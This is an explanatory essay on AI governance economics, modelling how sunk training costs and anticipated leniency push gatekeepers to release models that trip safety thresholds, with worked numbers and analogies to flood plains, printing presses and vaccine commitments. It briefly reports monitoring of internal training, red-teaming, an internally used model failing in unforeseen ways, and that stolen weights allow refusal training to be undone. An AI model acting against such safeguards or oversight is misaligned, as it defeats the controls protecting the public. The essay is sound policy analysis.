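# Sunk training costs and the pressure to release AI models that trip safety thresholds

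## How an AI model is trained, tested and released

Companies that build the most capable AI systems spend very large sums on each model before it earns anything. Many of them have promised to hold a model back, or to add protections, if tests show that it has reached a certain level of danger. Once a company has paid for training, it cannot recover the money by withholding the model, so it leans towards release, which can conflict with its promise. Economists studied the general problem long before AI, using the terms sunk costs and time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce in advance but no longer the best choice when the time comes to carry it out.

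In the AI industry, a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the best-known ones.

### From computing capacity to release

To train a model, a developer first needs many thousands of specialised chips, wired together in data centres. It buys them or rents them from a cloud company, often under contracts that run for years, and signs long before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. Not all of this spending is tied to a single model, because chips that the developer owns can later train another system or serve customers, although rented time cannot be reused once a training run has used it.

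Researchers then run many small experiments, because a mistake in the full-size run is expensive. They test different mixtures of training data, model designs and training methods on small models, then extrapolate the results to the big one. Many of these experiments fail. The salaries and computing time spent on them are part of the model's cost, though some of the lessons carry over to later models.

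Pre-training is the first large training run. The model is a huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It processes an enormous body of text and other data, repeatedly predicting the next fragment, and the training program adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months, and engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks such as repairing a program or solving a maths problem, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers often group this with other finishing work as "post-training". A developer can stop and restart this stage separately. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that, as of August 2026, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its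 latest models intended for deployment and was still holding back its largest planned run. The stage matters for safety because it can add abilities that the pre-trained model lacked. In its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before, and that it therefore releases better models more often.

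Safety testing is meant to find out what a model could do in the wrong hands or on its own, and whether the protections around it hold. To measure what a model could do, OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses a request, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. It starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have become dangerous. If the results leave doubt, the company can order what it calls deep dives, such as attacks on the model by human experts (red-teaming) or laboratory studies by outside groups. Even then, OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since someone may later find a better way to elicit them.

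These results are seldom a plain yes or no. The Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank, explained in a 2024 primer that the tests cheap enough to run are mostly easier than the dangerous tasks they stand in for. A model that cannot answer exam questions in biology is unlikely to be much use as an adviser on biological weapons, but one that answers them well may or may not be. Good performance on an easy test therefore leaves the developer unable to rule out the danger, but does not show that the danger exists. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), for example, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the highest level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing.

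AI developers usually test a model during training, before release and again afterwards. Over several months before the release of its 2024 model GPT-4o, OpenAI gave more than 100 outside testers access to snapshots from different stages of training. It reported this in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an intergovernmental scheme for collecting such accounts.

A company's staff use a model before it is released to the public, and sometimes it is never released. This internal deployment carries its own risks, because a model that writes code inside the company may have access to sensitive systems. It also reveals failures that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught, and the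 company paused access. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, for Astra, the company added a test of alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend) that could block internal use. The British government's AI Security Institute likewise observed in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

The final stage is release, when the developer offers the model to outside users, usually in steps. For example, GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get it within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The model begins to earn money from customers only at this stage, and each answer it gives them uses some computing time.

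### What a safety threshold requires

A safety threshold is a level of dangerous capability or risk, set in advance, that triggers required safeguards or a halt. The Carnegie Endowment calls the promise behind it an if-then commitment. If a model has capability X, the developer will delay its release, or even its development, until protections Y are in place. In the Endowment's example, a model could talk a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then offer the model only in a form from which a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because someone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse.

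Twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies by December 2025. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and compared the twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. The policies began as voluntary promises, but California now requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

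The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. In each, OpenAI is concerned with "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two thresholds.

A model reaches **High** when it significantly increases an existing risk. In cybersecurity, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It must also protect the model against theft during development and, for cybersecurity, have safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use.

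A model reaches **Critical** when it creates a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development as well, whether or not it plans to release them. Under the document, the company must also halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard.

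In 2025 OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to update its Preparedness Framework before it had one. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the Astra announcement, it said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When it released Astra, its first Critical model, in September, it still justified the release under the framework.

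Neither level amounts to a ban. A company whose model trips a threshold can usually proceed once it has built sufficient safeguards, which are measures that reduce the risk from the model. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the British AI governance research centre GovAI, sorts current safeguards by where they act. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data or train the model afterwards to refuse certain requests. Once people are using the model, developers can monitor what users ask for and restrict who gets access. Tests before release help developers choose among these measures. Protecting the weights is also a safeguard. All of these measures take resources. OpenAI, for example, estimated the overhead of its new monitoring of internal training and testing at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

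So someone has to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Whoever can approve or block a release, whether a company's leadership, its board or a regulator, is called a gatekeeper.

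The wording of OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework leaves the gatekeeper quite a lot of room. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post from the month the document was published, welcomed its clearer structure but objected that the sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance, so that the document "isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, since OpenAI does say it will set a target for how well each safeguard must work. But it sets the target while planning a particular deployment, when the model may already exist. The company also reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise and its own protections stay stricter than the competitor's.

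### Costs and gates

The financial terms are easier to explain with a building than with an AI model. Suppose a builder is putting up a block of flats to let. The whole job will cost 10 million dollars, and she has spent 8 million so far. That 8 million is a **sunk cost**, which is money already spent that no later decision can recover. (If she could sell some unused steel back to the supplier, that part would not be sunk.) The remaining 2 million, for lifts and kitchens, is an **avoidable cost**, because she saves it if she stops now. The rent she can expect, after upkeep, corresponds to an AI model's **release value**, which is what a developer earns from releasing the model minus the cost of running it for customers.

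A **training-stage gate** is a check that a developer must pass before starting or continuing a training run. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A **release gate** is a check that a finished model must pass before the developer offers it to outside users. At an early training-stage gate, the developer has spent little of the model's development budget. By the release gate, it has spent nearly all of it, and customers may be waiting.

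The most informative checks on an AI model tend to come late. The abilities that matter may appear only during reinforcement learning, the fullest tests need a nearly finished model, and some failures show up only when staff start using it. Developers can reduce this problem by testing checkpoints, and OpenAI says that it starts work on safeguards as soon as a model looks likely to cross a threshold. But it announced its doubts about Astra less than four weeks before releasing the model. That close to release, a developer has already paid for the experiments, the pre-training and much of the reinforcement learning. The costs it can still avoid are mainly those of more testing, better safeguards and serving customers.

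In an invented example, a training run costs $1 billion, and releasing the model earns $1.5 billion after the cost of serving customers. There is a 0.3 chance that the finished model trips a safety threshold, and nobody can tell in advance whether it will. If the developer releases a tripped model anyway, the expected harm (possible damage, weighted by how likely it is) is $1.2 billion, and it falls on other people. Before the run, the developer can keep its $1 billion by not training. By the time the test result arrives, that money is gone, and if the model has tripped the threshold, the gatekeeper has to decide whether to give up the $1.5 billion as well.

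## How sunk costs change the release decision

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, releasing it is worth $1.5 billion, and the expected harm from releasing it after it trips a safety threshold is $1.2 billion. The chance of a trip is 0.3, but a model that is certain to trip is an easier case to start with.

### The same model before and after training

Someone who gives equal weight to everyone affected, including the developer, would not train the model if they knew beforehand that it would trip a safety threshold. Training and releasing it would be worth 1,500 − 1,200 − 1,000 = −700.

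If the same person learns of the trip only after the run has finished, scrapping the model would recover none of the 1,000. Releasing it would bring in 1,500 and do 1,200 of harm, a gain of 300, so this person would release it. The harm and revenue are the same as before, and the only difference is that the 1,000 is now a sunk cost that can no longer be avoided.

The answer changes in this way whenever the expected harm lies between 500 and 1,500. Below 500, even a model that is certain to trip is worth training. Above 1,500, it is not worth releasing even after someone has paid for it. (These sums treat an unreleased model as worthless, although a developer could often delay it or use it internally.)

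A gatekeeper can choose to release the model without committing the sunk cost fallacy, which is the mistake of treating money already spent as a reason to carry on. The project ends at −1,000 if the gatekeeper scraps the model and at −700 if the gatekeeper releases it. Both totals include the 1,000 already spent, so release comes out 300 ahead whether or not that amount is counted. The case for release rests on the 1,500 still to be earned.

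The sunk cost fallacy shows up when the harm is larger. If the harm is 1,800, releasing the model loses 300, so a gatekeeper who reasons correctly scraps it. One who releases it anyway, so that the 1,000 already spent will not have been wasted, commits the fallacy, as people in psychologists' experiments sometimes do. The opposite mistake is to block the original model, with its harm of 1,200, because releasing it would leave the project 700 down, even though blocking it would leave the project 1,000 down.

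In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study how a regulator should limit the growth of a risky technology. They call a policy time-consistent if the regulator could not do better at any date by switching to a different one. In making this comparison, they correctly count payments made before that date as sunk.

The distinction affects the remedy. In the example, a reviewer who had no part in the original spending would also find that release is worth 300. Appointing such a reviewer might be all a company needed if gatekeepers released dangerous models because of a fallacy, since better reasoning would correct it.

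If nobody can change the 0.3 chance of a trip, the planner's preferences are consistent over time. A plan to train the model and release it whatever the tests show is worth 1,500 − 1,000 − 0.3 × 1,200 = 140, while a plan to train it and scrap it if it trips is worth 0.7 × 1,500 − 1,000 = 50. Releasing regardless is the better plan, and the planner will still prefer it after a trip. The planner will regret the run if the model trips, but regret after bad luck is not time inconsistency. The best plan and the later choice can differ only if the later choice influences something that happens earlier.

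### When the developer can make a trip less likely

Suppose the developer can cut the chance that the model trips a safety threshold from 0.3 to 0.05 by spending 100 on safety early in the project. For example, it might filter dangerous material out of the pre-training data or pay for research into training methods. It has to decide whether to spend the money before it knows how the model will turn out.

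If models that trip the threshold go on sale, the investment lowers expected harm from 360 to 60. It costs 100, so it is worthwhile for society as a whole, including the developer. Whether the developer wants to invest depends on who bears the harm and what the developer expects the gatekeeper to do.

In Case A, the developer bears all the harm, perhaps because courts make it compensate every victim in full. The project is worth 140 to the developer without the investment and 1,500 − 1,000 − 100 − 0.05 × 1,200 = 340 with it, so the developer invests out of self-interest. If the model still trips the threshold, the developer releases it, pays for the harm and is 300 better off than if it had scrapped the model. Society also gets 340, without anyone having to make a promise.

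In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) prove a more general version of this result for testing and releasing AI systems. If developers and society agree about the risks, a tax equal to the harm a system actually does to others leads its developer to make the socially best decisions.

Case A is fairly robust. The investment costs 100 and cuts the expected number of trips from 0.3 to 0.05, so it pays for itself as long as the developer expects to bear at least 400 of harm, a third of the total, for each tripped model it releases. But a developer may well expect to bear less than that, for example because it is too optimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers underestimate the risks compared with the rest of society, and show that the tax then fails because developers also underestimate their future tax bills.

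The developer may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes. An expected harm of 1,200 could be a 1% chance of damage worth 120,000. A company that can pay no more than the 1,500 it has earned would expect to pay only 15. Guerreiro and colleagues find that taxes on realised harm fail when the amount a developer can pay is limited in this way.

Some of the harm from an unsafe model reaches its developer through customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on someone else's AI model and bear costs when it proves unsafe. In that analysis, they will pay more for a safer model, which gives its provider a commercial reason to invest in safety. This incentive helps with harm to customers, but a stranger whose bank account is emptied with the model's help has no contract with the developer and cannot offer to pay more for a safer model.

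In Case B, the developer bears none of the harm, and a public-minded gatekeeper decides each case on its merits. If the model trips a safety threshold, the gatekeeper compares a gain of 300 from release with nothing from scrapping, and releases the model. The developer can predict this, so it knows it will earn 1,500 whether or not the model trips. It makes 500 without the safety investment and 400 with it, so it skips the investment, and society gets 140 instead of 340.

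The result in Case B is uncomfortable because nobody has made a mistake. The gatekeeper cares about the public, knows all the numbers and makes the best available choice every time a model comes up for release.

Assuming a public-minded gatekeeper is generous to current arrangements, in which a company's own leadership usually decides, as at OpenAI. A gatekeeper who cared only about the company would release the model for the full 1,500 and ignore the harm. But the assumption also makes the gatekeeper more lenient than some regulators would be. The gain of 300 is the developer's gain of 1,500 minus a loss of 1,200 to other people, so a gatekeeper who valued each dollar of the developer's earnings at less than 80 cents would block the model without any prior promise. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) point out in *Regulation and responsible innovation* that many agencies, such as the American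 drug regulator, the FDA, have a mandate to protect consumers rather than to maximise the total gain.

In Case C, the gatekeeper commits before training to blocking every model that trips. A trip now costs the developer the whole 1,500. Without the safety investment, the developer's expected payoff is 0.7 × 1,500 − 1,000 = 50. With it, the expected payoff is 0.95 × 1,500 − 1,100 = 325, so the developer invests. Society also gets 325, because no tripped model reaches the public.

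| | Developer's profit without the investment | Developer's profit with it | What the developer does | What society gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: developer bears the harm | 140 | 340 | Invests | 340 |
| Case B: others bear the harm, gatekeeper decides case by case | 500 | 400 | Does not invest | 140 |
| Case C: others bear the harm, gatekeeper must block | 50 | 325 | Invests | 325 |

Even when the developer invests in the precaution, one model in twenty will trip, and the rule in Case C then makes the gatekeeper give up a gain of 300. This is an average loss of 15 per model, so society gets 325 instead of the 340 in Case A. The rule is worth having only because it leads the developer to invest at the start. If the developer skipped the investment despite the rule, blocking tripped models would reduce society's total from 140 to 50.

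The developer does not have to be certain that the gatekeeper will keep its word. Skipping the investment raises the chance of a trip by 0.25, and a blocked model loses the developer 1,500. The investment is therefore worth 100 to the developer once it believes that a tripped model has a little over a one in four chance of being blocked. In this example, a rule the developer only half believes would work. But the developer knows that a gatekeeper with full discretion has no reason to block even one tripped model in four.

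If the gatekeeper could see whether a developer had invested in safety, it could let careful developers release models that trip a threshold and block only the careless ones. If developers believed it would do this, they would invest, and society would get the full 340. But the gatekeeper would have to be bound to this rule too, since blocking a careless developer's model also loses 300. It would be simpler to require the investment by law. Both approaches depend on an outsider being able to recognise safety spending, and Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, observes that safety research is hard to tell apart from research that makes models more capable.

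### Kydland and Prescott on rules and discretion

Case B is an example of a problem that economists have known about since the 1970s. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued that choosing the best policy at each date, given the current situation, fails in economic policy even if everyone agrees on the goal and the government knows exactly what its policies will do. It fails because people act on what they expect the government to do. The same method works well for steering a rocket, since the rocket's course doesn't depend on expectations about what the controller will do next.

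Their simplest example is a flood plain where it would be best for nobody to build houses. If houses do go up, however, it is worth building dams and levees to protect them. The government announces that it will not build any. Anyone who believed this would live somewhere else. But people can see that once enough houses are standing, the government will want to protect them, so they build there, and the army's engineers then build the levees. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, a plain-language account of the argument, adds that the public may come to treat such announcements as "cheap talk".

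The model that was certain to trip the threshold closely resembles the houses example. It should not have been trained, because the whole project is worth −700, but once it exists, releasing it is worth 300. A developer that bears none of the harm and expects leniency will train it and make 500. If the gatekeeper could credibly commit to refusing release, the developer would not start the run.

Case B has the same structure, except that the early decision is how carefully to build, not whether to build. The developer that skips the safety investment is like the family that builds on the flood plain. The gatekeeper's release of the tripped model is like the building of the levees, and a promise to block release is like the government's announcement.

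If the government could bind itself, nobody would settle on the flood plain, and keeping its promise would harm no one. In Case C, however, even a careful developer has a 0.05 chance of tripping the threshold, so the gatekeeper sometimes has to carry out its threat against someone who has behaved well. Similarly, in the St. Louis Fed's version of the flood-plain story, a river that seldom floods sweeps away some homes, and a strict rule against bail-outs leaves the innocent victims without help.

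Kydland and Prescott define a consistent policy as one that is best at each date, taking earlier decisions as given and assuming that later policies will be chosen in the same way. They then show with two periods why it falls short. Write S for the social objective, π₂ for the policy in the second period, and x₁ and x₂ for what people do in the first and second periods. A government that waits until the second period takes x₁ as fixed and adjusts π₂ until no further change would raise S. A government that plans in advance has to include one more term:

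(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people respond. The term before the multiplication sign is how much people's early behaviour changes when they expect a different later policy. The term in square brackets is the value to society of a change in that early behaviour, both directly and through its effect on what people do later. The two approaches agree only if one of these terms is zero.

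The example has the same two effects, though it needs no derivatives because the choice is yes-or-no. Suppose the gatekeeper switches from releasing tripped models to blocking them. If the developer's behaviour stayed the same, society would lose 90, going from 140 to 50. But the developer responds by investing, which takes society from 50 to 325, a gain of 275, so the net gain is 185. Once a model has tripped, the gatekeeper faces only the loss of 90, because the developer has already invested or failed to. In Case A, the effect through investment is zero, since a developer that bears the harm invests whatever the gatekeeper plans to do.

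The lenient gatekeeper fails because nothing makes it consider, when it decides, how the expectation of its decision affected people beforehand. Kydland and Prescott are explicit that myopia does not cause this kind of failure, because a consistent policymaker takes the whole future into account.

Kydland and Prescott applied their work mainly to inflation. A government can reduce unemployment for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expect. Once people learn to expect this, inflation is higher and unemployment is no lower. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), which explains why they received that year's economics prize, traces the central bank reforms of the 1990s to this work.

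Kydland and Prescott's other short example is patents. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone use it, but inventors who expected that would have less reason to invent. Here the government is tempted to be too hard on people who have already invested, whereas on the flood plain and in Case B it is tempted to be too soft.

### What creates the inconsistency

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences stresses that the problem does not come from a conflict between the government's aims and those of its citizens. Case B is similar in that the gatekeeper wants what is best for society, but the example depends on the developer not sharing that aim. If the developer bore the harm, it would make the investment, and the gatekeeper's leniency would do no damage.

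The problem also requires a developer that anticipates leniency. If a developer wrongly expected the gatekeeper to block tripped models, it would invest, and the gatekeeper could then release the occasional tripped model and collect the full 340. This could hardly last, because developers would learn from each release to expect leniency. Kydland and Prescott note that the problem arises even when people cannot forecast policy perfectly, as long as they have some idea of how policymakers will respond.

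External harm and anticipated leniency create the inconsistency, but leniency is the right choice at the gate only because the developer's cost is sunk. Suppose that the developer could recover its 1,000 by scrapping the model, perhaps by selling unused computing time. The gatekeeper would then compare 300 from release with 1,000 from scrapping, and would block the model with no need for a promise. The developer would expect this and invest, for a profit of 375 against 350.

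A reasonable objection is that developers train one model after another, so the gatekeeper's reputation matters. The gatekeeper loses 300 today by blocking a model that trips a threshold. If the block convinced the developer that future trips would also lead to blocks, the gatekeeper would gain 185 on each later model, and two later models would more than make up for the loss. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences acknowledges that other outcomes are possible when a game has no final period.

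A reputation for refusing releases might well help a patient regulator that expects to review many models. It would help less if the gatekeeper were a chief executive who expected to leave soon, or if each new model looked so different that people could dismiss the last decision as a special case. The gatekeeper who makes the first costly refusal also cannot be sure that developers will draw the intended lesson.

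### Formal models of AI development

Economists have recently published quite a few models of AI regulation, but none seems to match Case B closely. A close match would include a training cost that is sunk by the time of the release decision, safety spending that the developer chooses beforehand, and a gatekeeper whose leniency the developer foresees.

Figueroa and colleagues come closest to modelling this decision. In their model, a firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether it is harmful. The more it devotes to investigating, the less likely it is to succeed with the product. A regulator can act only once the product is on sale. It can then investigate, impose fines, or try to ban the product, sometimes without proof of harm.

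They find that rules which lead the regulator to act efficiently at that late stage leave the firm with no reason to investigate early. If the expected harm is small, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so a firm that uncovers harm only gets fined. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown. A firm could escape the ban by revealing exactly how harmful its product is, but the fine would take all its profit. To get the firm to do any early research, the law has to make the regulator act inefficiently later, for instance by letting it ban products without proof even when the expected harm is small.

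This is much like the bargain in Case C, where society accepts a bad decision at the gate in return for a good one at the start. But in their model, early research reveals harm but does not reduce it, and no large training bill affects the regulator's decision. Their regulator also tends to be too cautious, because it cares more about consumers than about profits, while the gatekeeper in Case B is too lenient.

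Older work on pollution has a structure closer to Case B. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) analyses a regulator that announces a standard before the technology to meet it cheaply exists. Firms decide how much to spend developing that technology, and the regulator can revise the standard after seeing the results. A single firm has a reason to hold back, because the regulator will relax the rule if compliance remains expensive. Puller cites claims that American carmakers delayed emission standards in the 1970s by holding back in this way. A developer that skips its safety investment is doing something fairly similar.

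Puller's main result, however, is that rules do not always beat discretion. When several firms compete, a firm that is good at meeting a standard may want a stricter standard because it would hurt rivals more. Whirlpool, for example, invested heavily in energy-efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stricter rules. If this rivalry is strong enough, a regulator that cannot commit may get more clean technology than one that can. An AI developer with unusually good safeguards could have a similar motive to invest if it expected a gatekeeper to tighten the standard for everyone. Case B leaves out this possibility because it has only one developer.

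Dijkstra (2002), in *Time Consistency and Investment Incentives in Environmental Policy*, examines how much a polluting firm invests. The more capacity the firm builds, the more output it is best for the regulator to allow. If the regulator commits in advance, the outcome is the best possible, at least when the firm can invest any amount it likes. If the regulator sets an output limit only after the firm has invested, the firm builds too much. The firm is like a developer that trains a model it knows will trip a safety threshold.

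In two of the economic models of AI regulation, the regulator does not need to commit to future decisions in advance. In the main result of Guerreiro and colleagues, a regulator first limits an AI system to a trial group of users, then approves or withdraws it based on the trial results. Society still gets the best outcome when the regulator makes each decision as it arises. Koh and Sanguanmoo model a regulator that caps how fast a firm may scale up a technology and adjusts the cap as information arrives. They prove that, among policies with the best worst-case guarantee, this is the only one a regulator will always want to stick to.

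These results do not contradict Case B, because the developer in both models has no way to make its technology safer beforehand. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the system already exists at the start. Koh and Sanguanmoo do consider a technology that becomes safer over time, but the rate depends on the date and the scale of use, not on the firm's safety spending. Deciding case by case does no harm in these models because there is no early safety effort that leniency could discourage.

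Other models include commitment but use it for a different purpose. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can keep a promise about risk and a promise about speed at the same time, not whether it would be tempted to break them. The regulator divides computing power among safety research, capability research and customers, and there is no later decision about whether to release a finished AI model.

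*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) treats regulation as a commitment device for two companies, one that builds a general model and one that adapts it. Some rules make the technology safer and both companies better off than they would be without regulation. But weak rules can lead the company that builds the general model to spend less on safety than it would without regulation.

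In other models, developers release dangerous systems because they fear their rivals. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race in which each side would suffer the same loss from a catastrophe whoever caused it. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect the choice between deploying and waiting, and both sides may rush ahead with a project whose expected value is negative.

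Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first to market can also cause premature release, even when liability would give a single firm the right incentives. Their model has no training cost, so sunk costs cannot explain this result.

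## Hold-up: who gains bargaining power once the money is spent

The analysis so far assumes that the gatekeeper only approves or rejects a finished model. Real gatekeepers also bargain with developers over which safeguards are enough, how long testing should last and who gets access first. Money already spent changes what each side can demand. In what economists call hold-up, one side makes an investment it cannot undo, and the other uses the bargaining power it gains as a result.

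### The printing press

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains hold-up with the example of a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher and charges $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day and paying it off costs $4,000, so the owner breaks even. Once the press is in place, moving it elsewhere would bring in only $1,000 a day, and the only other publisher who could use it without moving it would pay $3,500. The first publisher can now claim that business is bad and offer slightly more than $3,500. The owner accepts, because every alternative is worse, and loses nearly $2,000 a day on an investment that made sense at the time.

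The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that cannot find another printer by tonight stands to lose a lot, so the owner can allege a breakdown and ask for more than $5,500. Klein and colleagues note that even an illegal threat to remove the press is credible, since the newspaper would suffer long before a court could help.

A contract that covered every situation would prevent both tricks. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) summarize why Oliver Williamson and other economists thought such contracts are rarely available. The two sides have to invest before they know what will happen, and they cannot write terms for every possibility. When they renegotiate, the investor loses part of the return, so people invest too little in anything valuable only to one partner. AI safety policies leave a similar gap when they ask only for "sufficient" safeguards.

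The same problem arises between companies and governments. Goldberg (1976), in *Regulation and Administered Contracts*, treats regulation as a long-term contract that an agency administers on behalf of many people. Blackmon and Zeckhauser, in *Fragile Commitments And The Regulatory Process*, study utilities. A utility's investments become vulnerable to the regulator as soon as they are irreversible, because the company cannot, for example, move a nuclear power station to a state with more favorable regulation.

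### When the developer has the stronger hand

In the running example, a gatekeeper who counts everyone's gains and losses equally would accept expected harm of up to $500 million before training, but up to $1.5 billion once the developer has spent $1 billion. By finishing the model before asking to release it, the developer raises the limit by $1 billion.

This hold-up is unusual because it benefits the side that spent the money. It works because the gatekeeper cares about what the money bought. Other people may also depend on the model. Customers have made plans around it, investors have counted on the sales, and some jobs may depend on the launch. All of them can explain how a refusal would hurt them, but most of the people the model might harm don't know they are the ones at risk.

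The developer can use this position to avoid paying for safeguards. Suppose a model is certain to trip its threshold, and safeguards costing 200 would cut the expected harm from 1,200 to 100. Before training, the gatekeeper can insist on the safeguards, and a developer that bears none of the harm will agree because it still makes 300. After training, the developer can say that the safeguards would take too long and offer the model without them. If the gatekeeper believes this, release is worth 300 and refusal nothing, so the gatekeeper allows the release.

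The developer may be bluffing. It would still earn 1,300 from releasing the model with the safeguards, so it would give in to a gatekeeper who could hold out. The result depends on who can wait longer. A developer with rivals close behind cannot wait very long, but an official facing angry customers may not be able to either.

Polluting firms do the same when they hold back on cleaner technology so that the regulator will relax its rule. Gersbach and Glazer's *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* shows that an emissions tax may not prevent this, but that tradeable permits can, even if nobody trades them. Permits would work poorly for dangerous AI models, because a single release could do most of the damage, whereas the harm from pollution depends on total emissions.

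A binding refusal rule is the more natural remedy for AI. If the gatekeeper must block any model that trips a threshold without adequate safeguards, the developer gains nothing by finishing such a model and then presenting it.

### When the gatekeeper has the stronger hand

Suppose the model passes its tests but the gatekeeper still asks for more, such as another round of testing, a slower launch or a contribution to a public fund. Before training, the developer would accept demands costing up to 500. After training, it would accept demands costing almost 1,500, because keeping some of the 1,500 is better than keeping none. If it gave up the full 1,500, it would lose 1,000 overall.

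The gatekeeper can deter training without taking the whole release value. If the two sides split the 1,500 equally, the developer gets 750 and loses 250 on the project. A developer that expects an equal split won't train the model, even though training it would have produced a net gain of 500. It will train only if it expects to keep at least two thirds of the release value.

A gatekeeper who counts the developer's earnings in full would instead ask only for safeguards that prevent more harm than they cost. If those safeguards cost more than 500, the project was not worth starting, and society loses nothing when the developer stays away, assuming that customers gain nothing beyond what they pay. The danger comes from a gatekeeper who gives the developer's profits little weight, as a regulator with a mandate to protect consumers might. The two kinds of hold-up therefore tend to affect different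 gatekeepers, since one who cares about the developer's earnings is easy to pressure and one who doesn't is tempted to keep adding demands.

Klein and colleagues argue that common ownership often solves hold-up, which is why newspapers generally own their presses. Book publishers generally do not, because they can print almost anywhere and are in less of a hurry. A company whose leadership decides on releases has made an arrangement similar to the newspapers', since outsiders can neither add demands after training nor refuse a release.

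Hold-up by the gatekeeper could also reduce spending on safety. Suppose again that spending 100 early cuts the chance of a trip from 0.3 to 0.05, and that the gatekeeper must block every model that trips. The spending raises the chance of a release by 0.25, so it is worthwhile if the developer expects to keep at least 400 of the 1,500. Hold-up would therefore have to take more than 1,100 to stop the safety work, but a developer that expected to give up more than about 340 would not train at all. Safety work late in a training run is more exposed, because by then the developer has spent most of the 1,000 and will finish the model even if it expects to keep much less.

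In Figueroa and colleagues' model, the firm likewise skips early research into harms if fines would take its whole profit, so the law may have to limit fines even when the expected harm is large. But a firm that cannot sell anything without evidence about how harmful its product is may do more research than is worthwhile for society.

A refusal rule does not help a developer in this position, because it covers only models that fail. The developer needs a binding promise from the gatekeeper to approve any model that meets conditions stated before training.

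### How donors made a binding promise to vaccine makers

Vaccines offer an example of such a promise. A company that develops a vaccine for poor countries has to pay for research and factories before it bargains with aid agencies, which can then push the price down towards the cost of making one more dose. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) shows in a model that a company builds too little capacity when it bargains with a donor after sinking these costs.

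Under an advance market commitment, donors pledge a fund before a company invests. The fund tops up the price of each dose poor countries buy until the money runs out, and in return the company agrees to keep its price low afterwards. Kremer and colleagues assume the donors lock the money in an escrow account. If the donors could spend it on something else, the basic version of the scheme would give the company no reason to invest.

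If the promised fund pays a fixed subsidy per dose, a company with no competitors can build a small factory and collect the whole fund slowly. A bigger factory would only bring the money sooner. Kremer and colleagues therefore recommend tying payments to the amount the company commits to supply.

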